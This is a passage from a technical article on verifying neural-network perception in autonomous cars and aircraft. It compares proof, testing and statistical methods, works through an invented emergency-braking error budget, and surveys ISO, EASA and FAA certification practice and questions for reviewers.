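An engineer can divide the states of a system with two state variables into cells and attempt a proof for each cell. Such proofs left large regions unresolved when there were four variables. Fitted contracts have handled systems with six and twelve variables, though conformance was much lower with twelve. Simulation is usually the only practical option for traffic with many road users.

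Sometimes the engineer can remove a variable by fixing it at its worst value, but only if the same value is the worst in every state. For example, if the proof assumes a wet road on every drive, friction is no longer a variable, but the car will brake earlier than necessary on dry days.

### Can the data support the required failure rate?

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly takes three million hours of driving without an accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day would need more than ten years, and the cars would be unverified all that time. Leahy and colleagues therefore recommend deriving reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system that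 together achieve the target.

A direct test of the target is better when it is feasible, because it includes effects that nobody thought to model. When it isn't feasible, the engineer has to split the target into parts and find evidence for each. A proof can cover some of these parts, but the engineer still needs data to show how often the proof's assumptions hold.

### How often will the network change?

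A proof about a network's weights applies only to those weights, so it must be repeated whenever the network is retrained. For a team that retrained every month, repeating even the unfinished proof for the colour braking benchmark would take 6,600 GPU-hours a year.

With a perception contract, the proof that the loop is safe doesn't involve the network, so retraining doesn't invalidate the proof. The team only has to check again that the network conforms to the contract. For example, a test set of 60,000 five-second approaches to an obstacle, recorded at 20 frames a second, contains six million images. A graphics processor that handles 100 images a second can run them all through the new network in about 17 hours.

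| Evidence | New network | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network alone | Repeat | Stands |
| Closed-loop proof with a surrogate camera | Repeat | Repeat |
| Perception model from counterexamples | Rebuild | Search for new errors |
| Contract: proof that the loop is safe | Stands | Repeat |
| Contract: conformance | Measure again | Measure again if the contract changes |
| Conformal bound for whole drives | Collect new drives | Collect new drives |

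Reusing a test set across versions of a network raises the chance that a bad one passes. At 95% confidence, a network that violates its contract too often still has up to a 5% chance of passing. If the team tests ten such versions on the same data, the chance that at least one passes can reach 50%. Keeping that chance at 5% would take about 106,000 approaches instead of 60,000. If the team also trains on the failures it finds, the data no longer provide an independent test.

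The safety case also depends on the computer that runs the network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects an impact analysis whenever a developer changes this hardware or its software, so earlier approval does not carry over automatically. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will at first approve only networks that stay fixed after deployment.

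### The methods side by side

| Method | Access needed | What the guarantee covers | Main cost | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification | Weights and a formal property | Every input in a stated set | Computing time | The property says little about the vehicle |
| Closed-loop proof with a surrogate camera | Weights, camera model, equations of motion | Every run with generated images | Computing time, which rises steeply with more state variables | Real images differ from generated ones |
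| Falsification | Runnable system and simulator | No guarantee if it finds nothing | Simulation runs | The search misses a failure |
| Failure-rate estimation | Runnable system, simulator, scenario probabilities | The failure rate for those scenarios | Very many runs | The scenarios omit a rare situation |
| Perception model from counterexamples | Simulator with true states and estimates | Runs whose errors the model contains | Repeated searches and redesign | An error occurs that the model lacks |
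| Perception contract | Controller, equations of motion, labelled data | Runs in which every estimate conforms | Labelled data | Unusual images cause violations |
| Confusion matrix with model checking | Labelled data for each state | A failure probability for the modelled errors | Labelled data | Errors repeat from frame to frame |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled drives | A new drive like the old ones, with a chosen probability | Independent drives | Conditions or driving behaviour change |
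| Run-time monitor | Live estimates or internal values | Only the problems it detects | False alarms | A wrong estimate looks normal |

### An error budget for emergency braking

An invented example shows how to combine the evidence. A company allows one collision with a stationary obstacle per 10 million km. Its cars meet an obstacle that requires emergency braking once every 1,000 km, so the system is allowed to fail in at most 1 of 10,000 approaches. As in the earlier calculation, the car travels at 20 m/s and tolerates an overestimate of 5 m.

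The engineer splits the allowance into three parts:

| Cause of failure | Allowed per 100,000 approaches | Evidence needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contract violation inside the design domain | 5 | 60,000 labelled approaches without a violation |
| Departure from the design domain without an alarm | 3 | 200 departures without a missed alarm |
| Everything else, such as brakes, computers and the response to an alarm | 2 | Component failure rates, code verification and brake tests |
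| **Total** | **10** | |

The budget counts approaches instead of frames, so it allows any correlation between errors within an approach. It also treats every contract violation as a collision, which is conservative because a single wrong estimate often doesn't cause one.

The figure of 200 departures depends on how often the car leaves its design domain. Suppose 12 of 10,000 recorded approaches took place in fog or snow that the domain excludes. With 95% confidence, the true share is at most about 0.2%. The monitor may then miss up to 1.5% of departures, because 0.2% × 1.5% is 3 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 200 departures. At the observed rate, the fleet would need about 167,000 approaches to encounter 200, so the company has to deliberately test cars in fog and snow.

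The contract is the part the company cannot meet. Collecting 60,000 approaches on the road would take 60 million km of driving. On a test track, at 50 runs a day, it would take 1,200 working days. Approaches to queues at traffic lights are much more common, but they are not representative of approaches to broken-down lorries at night.

The company has 20,000 labelled approaches. Even with no violations, these would only show a rate below 15 per 100,000, which already exceeds the total budget. In fact, the camera network violated the contract in 30 of them. The engineer first considers two changes to the car:

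| Change | Violations in 20,000 approaches | Upper limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 203 |
| Braking threshold raised from 46 m to 50 m | 2 | 31 |
| Speed limited to 15 m/s | 0 | 15 |

Raising the threshold helps because the car then tolerates an overestimate of 9 m, but the car will also brake earlier and brake unnecessarily more often. Driving at 15 m/s helps because the estimate then matters only within about 23 m of the obstacle, where the network performs better. Neither change meets the allowance of 5. The network may already be good enough at 15 m/s, but the company doesn't have the data to show it.

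A second sensor reduces the data needed. Suppose the engineer raises the threshold to 50 m and adds a radar that can trigger the brakes by itself. The camera's limit is 31 violations per 100,000 approaches, so the radar may miss the obstacle in at most 16% of those violations. To show this, the engineer needs 18 approaches in which the camera fails, and the radar must detect the obstacle in all of them. The recordings contain only two such camera failures, but the team can recreate the conditions on a track in a day.

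This test is informative only if the staged failures resemble those on the road. Multiplying the failure rates of the camera and radar would be a mistake, because heavy spray can affect both. Radar software often ignores stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, so the engineer cannot assume the radar will pass.

Narrowing the design domain is another option, but it shifts part of the risk to the monitor that detects departures from the domain. Suppose low sun occurs in 5% of approaches and caused 20 of the 30 violations. Excluding it leaves 10 violations in 19,000 approaches, which gives an upper limit on the violation rate of 89 per 100,000. Departures from the domain rise from 0.2% to 5.2% of approaches, so the monitor must miss no more than 0.06% of them, and its test grows from 200 departures to 5,200. The car can avoid most of this extra testing by calculating the sun's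 height from its clock and position, but it cannot calculate whether there is fog. Domain boundaries that the car can check without relying on perception are therefore preferable.

With the higher threshold and the radar, the budget depends on four statistical limits, on camera violations, radar misses, departures and missed alarms. Each limit has 95% confidence, so all four hold together with at least 80% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, each limit needs 98.75%, which makes every test that must pass without a failure almost 50% larger.

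### From the budget to a safety case

A safety case arranges such evidence under claims that a reviewer can challenge one at a time. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, develop a structure for this in research sponsored by the FAA, although it is not FAA policy. Their hypothetical system uses cameras to align an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. The argument makes three claims:

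- Intent: the requirements describe correctly and completely what the system should do.
- Correctness: the system meets these requirements under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: no part of the system beyond what the requirements call for has an unacceptable effect.

For the braking car, intent would cover the choice of contract and the failure allowance. Conformance tests would support correctness. The innocuity claim would need an analysis of unwanted effects, such as sudden braking on an empty road.

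Paul and colleagues give the aircraft three cameras, each with its own network and a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. The flight management system signals a failure when all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. This alarm will not sound if the networks make the same mistake, which is a real risk if they were trained on the same images.

The filter may also accept images on which the network performs badly. The example network's squared error was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions. Because its training data included night images, a filter that looks for unfamiliar images would probably accept them, so the engineer needs separate test results for night. Because a network can return a wrong estimate for a normal-looking image, Paul and colleagues require other parts of the aircraft to handle failures that the perception software cannot prevent. They also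 keep the data for final qualification separate from the development data.

### What standards and regulators accept

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in glare. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Neither standard prescribes a particular verification method or a failure rate that every vehicle must meet.

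ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes properties that developers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. According to Ansys, a simulation software company, the techniques the document suggests include robustness testing, scenario-based testing and synthetic data. Developers also have to re-evaluate the safety argument periodically while the vehicles are in use. A draft ISO/IEC specification on testing AI systems includes theorem proving and model checking as verification methods.

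Aviation is stricter. Each component has a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only in applications without level A or B components, and only if the developers trained it offline on labelled data. The runway system that Paul and colleagues describe is level A, so it would not qualify.

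EASA is still developing its rules. Its first proposal, a response to the EU's AI Act, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

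Under existing guidance, developers must test performance on independent data and quantify how well the network generalises to new inputs. But Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods satisfy EASA's objectives. An applicant therefore has to agree with the agency on what evidence is acceptable.

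Formal methods may become part of that evidence. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that these methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. Their practical example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. They found that the tools need further development for larger problems, so the study gives little support to a proof about a camera network in flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that formal methods are still being explored as an accepted form of evidence.

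The FAA decides case by case how to certify machine-learning systems. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on an approach for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The agency wants evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data. Conformance tests can estimate the expected error, and white-box analysis can bound the sensitivity.

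The evidence used for ordinary software works poorly for neural networks. Developers of aircraft software measure how much of the program their tests exercise, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network.

The two agencies are helping to write a joint industry standard, ED-324, but its first edition will cover only levels C and D. Publication was planned for mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

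### Questions for a reviewer

When Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions behind published guarantees, 54% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. A reviewer who reads that a perception system is "verified" will therefore often have to ask for the missing assumptions:

1. What did the developers verify: the network, the closed loop or a simplified model of either?
2. Which images does the result cover, and how do the developers know that the real camera's images are among them?
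3. Is the result a proof, a search that found nothing or a statistical limit? For a statistical limit, does it apply to a frame, an approach or a whole drive, and how many independent samples support it?
4. How does the module perform in the states where an error is most dangerous?
5. Which versions of the network, controller and hardware did the developers test, and what did they repeat after the last change?
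6. Did anyone use the test data to train the network, choose between versions or set a threshold?
7. How often does the vehicle leave its design domain, how often does the monitor miss this, and does the response to an alarm work without reliable perception?
8. Which faults did the developers plant to check their own method, and did it find them?
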